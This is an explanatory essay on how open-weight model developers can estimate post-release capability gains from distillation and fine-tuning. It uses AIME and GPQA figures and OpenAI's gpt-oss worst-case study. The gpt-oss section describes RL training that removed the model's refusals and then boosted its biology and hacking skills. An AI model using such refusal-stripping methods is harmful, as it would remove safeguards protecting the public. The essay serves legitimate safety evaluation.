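A developer can also measure the model as it is and add an allowance based on how much earlier models improved. Points are a poor unit for this, because a model that already scores 84% cannot gain 46 points. The share of errors removed is easier to carry from one test to another. If a model scores $s$ and later training removes a share $r$ of its errors, its new score is

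$$s' = s + r(1 - s).$$

To keep $s'$ below a danger level $T$, the model must score less than

$$s_{\max} = \frac{T - r}{1 - r}$$

at release. Suppose the danger level on some test is 70%. If later training removes 30% of errors, roughly what DeepSeek's students achieved on GPQA Diamond, the model must score below 57%. If it removes 63%, as the 32-billion-parameter student's training did on AIME 2024, the model must score below 19%.

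The formula's result depends heavily on $r$, which ranged from 26% to 79% across the three tests and three students for which before-and-after scores exist. In September 2024 a developer would have had to estimate $r$ from voting or from training on short solutions, and both would have given a figure far too low. Setting $r$ to 30% would have predicted a score of 49% for Qwen2.5-32B on AIME 2024, a gain about half as large as the actual one.

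Developers today have better figures, but these come mostly from mathematics, programming and science exams. Nobody can calculate $r$ from OpenAI's experiment on cyber tasks, because the published accounts do not give the student's score before training.

### Keeping a gap in time

A developer can leave a gap in time by delaying publication and repeating the tests as new methods and teachers appear. With a two-month delay, Alibaba could have trained on traces from its own QwQ-32B-Preview, as NovaSky did to get 43.3% on AIME 2024. After four months, it could also have used R1. But Alibaba could not have known in September that four months would be long enough, and the gains continued after that. Llama 3.1 8B, published in July 2024, reached 50.4% with DeepSeek's traces in January 2025 and 62.5% with NVIDIA's later that year.

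A developer can also measure the gap between its open model and the best existing models. It assumes that outsiders will eventually bring the open model up to the level of the strongest model at the time, and publishes only if that level is safe. In September 2024, a developer using this rule would have expected the student to reach o1-mini's 70.0%, close to its actual score of 72.6%.

Some of that success is luck, because the prediction depends on which model is used for comparison. On GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek's student reached 62.1%, while o1-mini scored 60.0% and o1-preview 73.3%. The assumption is also far too cautious for small models. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student reached only 28.9% on AIME. Applying the assumption to every release would block many harmless models as soon as one closed model became dangerous. That would be a loss, since DeepSeek presents distilled models as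 a way to give people with little computing power access to AI.

### Testing again after release

Re-testing in January 2025 would have found the whole jump, but by then Alibaba could no longer withdraw the weights. The results can still help the developer decide about its next model and help people defend against misuse. They also provide the before-and-after figures needed to set an allowance. Such tests take little compute, because outsiders often publish the retrained models and training on s1's traces takes about 7 GPU-hours.

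The table applies each method to Qwen2.5-32B.

| Method | Score it points to on AIME 2024 | Would it have caught the jump? |
|---|---|---|
| Test the instruct model as released | 26.7 | No |
| Train on short solutions available in September 2024 | Probably no higher | No |
| Train by RL, without a teacher | 47.0 | Less than half |
| Add an allowance of 30% of errors | 49 | About half |
| Wait two months and train on QwQ's traces | 43.3 | Part of it |
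| Assume the model will match o1-mini | 70.0 | Nearly all |
| Limit retraining to 1% of original compute | None | No |
| Re-test in January 2025 | 72.6 | Yes, but after release |

Only the comparison with a stronger existing model would have predicted nearly all of the gain before release. It is also the crudest method, so a developer would do better to treat its result as an upper estimate and the result of a fine-tuning trial as a lower one.

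### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI combined these two methods in 2025 before it released gpt-oss, its open-weight reasoning model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They point out that developers of other recent open models had estimated harm mainly from how often the released version refused unsafe requests, although an attacker can retrain that version.

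OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a model comparable to gpt-oss-120b from scratch. They then played that role by training a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b with the RL software OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

The first step was a short round of RL that rewarded compliance, to remove the model's refusals. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell close to zero, and it kept its scores on tests such as GPQA.

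For biology, they trained the model to search the web while reasoning. The training material included the WMDP questions on biology and chemistry, and laboratory protocols in which the model had to find errors that OpenAI's o3 had inserted. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden string of text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

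| Area | Result after retraining |
|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's four tests | One point better than o3 on one test, worse on the other three |
| Biology, four outside tests by SecureBio | About level with o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1-0528 with web search |
| Professional hacking challenges | Slight gain, within the margin of error, and below o3 |
| Five simulated networks | No successes without hints, for any model |

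The retrained model beat the human expert baseline of about 20% on long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The original model had scored zero because it refused to answer. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gain to removing refusals and adding web search. Neither helped with hacking, where the original model never refused and the retrained model did not try to search 74% of the time. The retrained model's hacking failures were mostly general, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches.

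They also tried trace distillation by running an internal predecessor of o3 on some of the hacking challenges and training gpt-oss on its successful attempts. In a second version, gpt-oss first reworded each message to bring the text closer to its own style. Neither version helped. The other techniques they tried, such as having the model choose the best of several possible next steps, added no more than four percentage points. They estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set. An attacker who searches public code for flaws on a private computer could make that many attempts, but one who breaks into live systems would risk detection.

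### How much margin the study left

Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" capability in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. The definition does not set how far below this level a model should be when its weights become public.

In practice, OpenAI assessed retrained gpt-oss by comparing it with o3, which it had judged to be below High. Retrained gpt-oss was no better than o3 overall. In biology this may leave only a small margin, since OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High. In cyber security the margin looked wider, because OpenAI judged even its most capable released models to be well below High.

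Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that more pretraining on biology could bring further gains. One comparison suggests those gains might be modest. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology data in gpt-oss's pretraining, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, whose data OpenAI had not reduced in this way.

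They also did not retrain the rival open models, which gave gpt-oss an advantage in those comparisons. This may make gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it is. Erring in that direction is safer, but that bias would not correct for a better teacher appearing later.

### Was the jump a one-time step?

The gains of January 2025 may have been so large because the models had never learned to reason at length. If so, a model released with that ability has much less to gain, and a developer can use a narrower margin. The gpt-oss result fits this explanation, because further training on a stronger model's traces did not measurably improve its hacking.

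Later results for Qwen2.5-32B fit this pattern too. Training on DeepSeek's first traces raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 26.7% to 72.6%. In a later experiment with about half a million mathematics problems, the same model reached 78.5% with traces from the updated R1 and 82.0% with traces from gpt-oss-120b. The first step removed 63% of the errors, while the improvement from 72.6% to 82.0% removed only 34% of the remaining errors. These figures are approximate because the training sets and test settings differed, but the first step was clearly the largest.

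DeepSeek's Qwen3 student beat Alibaba's own reasoning version of the same base model by 10 points on AIME 2024. This gain is smaller than those of early 2025, but it still means about 42% fewer errors. The result shows that a developer's own reasoning training can leave room for others to do better, though it doesn't show what happens when someone trains a finished reasoning model further.

The strongest evidence against the view that models gain only once from this training comes from tasks done on a computer. Qwen3-4B could already reason at length when Kopiczko and colleagues trained it on an OpenAI model's visible outputs, yet it gained 41 points on tasks in simulated apps and 25 points on software repair. These gains are as large as many of those in mathematics from first training a model on reasoning traces.

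A model that has learned one way of working can still improve a lot when it learns another. A developer can reasonably assume smaller gains in skills that its own training has already covered well, but not in skills where the model is still weak.

The gpt-oss result is weaker support for the one-time view than it first appears, because the examples came from fewer than 264 challenges and the teacher, a forerunner of o3, was not far ahead of the student. OpenAI's later cyber experiment found some benefit from a much stronger teacher's exact reasoning, but it used a different student and different tests, so it doesn't show whether a stronger teacher would have improved gpt-oss.

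### Teachers that do not exist yet

Tests before release cannot include teacher models that have not been built yet. Both methods OpenAI used for gpt-oss have this weakness. An internal model stands in for the teachers of the next few months at best, and today's strongest model will not stay the strongest.

A developer can still estimate how much a stronger teacher helps by training the same student on traces from successive generations of teachers. The s1 project did this on a small scale when it replaced Gemini's traces with R1's, which nearly doubled the student's AIME 2025 score. If each generation adds less than the one before, as seems to have happened with Qwen2.5-32B in mathematics, the developer has some reason to think the student is approaching its limit. If the gains are still large, the release margin should be wider.

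Such a trend is only a rough guide. It can break when a new kind of training appears, as it did with o1. A teacher's test scores also do not reliably predict how well its traces will work for training other models.

Companies could also try to hide later teachers' reasoning. *Countering Model Distillation* (2026), by the American research organisation RAND, argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentives to distil, even if they raise the cost or make the students much worse. Open-weight teachers show their reasoning anyway, so developers should plan on better traces becoming available.

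### Whether anyone needs the older model

Someone who can run a strong open teacher could use it directly instead of training an older model on its traces. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, higher than any of the students trained on its traces in January 2025, so the students gave R1's users no new ability in contest mathematics. On this argument, the danger comes from publishing the teacher, and the older model adds little to it.

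Wallace and colleagues reason similarly when they give extra weight to differential harm, meaning how much a release adds to what existing models already allow. They found that on most biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level before retraining.

The argument holds when the teacher is open and easy to run. R1 is open but large, and DeepSeek's example instructions for running it use 16 data-centre chips. A 32-billion-parameter student needs about 64 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on one chip. More people can therefore run the student, at lower cost and with less chance of being noticed.

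The argument fails when the teacher is closed. A company that sells access to a model can refuse dangerous requests and suspend accounts. If an older open model learns the same skills from the closed model's traces, users of the open model face neither control. The margin therefore matters most when closed models are well ahead of open ones in a dangerous skill.

Wallace and colleagues themselves raise another problem with comparing each release only with its predecessors. If six developers in turn each publish a model 3 points better than the best open one, each adds little, but together they add 18 points. They recommend considering absolute risk as well, so that a series of small gains does not bring open models to a dangerous level.

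### From contest problems to dangerous tasks

Most of the large gains are in contest mathematics, so a developer who applied them directly to biology would probably set too wide a margin. Distillation removed a quarter to a third of models' errors on science exam questions but did not improve their results on tests of obscure knowledge. Wallace and colleagues likewise argue that many harmful abilities depend more on combining knowledge about the world than on reasoning.

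The biology results for gpt-oss suggest that the margin should account for removing refusals and adding web search before it accounts for better reasoning. An evaluator who tested the model with its refusals intact and without web search would have missed most of the improvement, regardless of which reasoning traces were available. For biology, evaluators should measure a model that complies with every request and has good tools, and can then make a smaller allowance for better reasoning.

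For cyber security, by contrast, a developer should include records of long computer tasks in its trial, give the student a large token budget, and keep a wider margin than the 2025 result alone would suggest. The retrained gpt-oss failed at hacking mainly because it managed time and tools badly. The Qwen3 students improved greatly at long tasks in simulated apps and real software after learning from a stronger model's work. The same training might have fixed gpt-oss's failures, but nobody has shown that it would.
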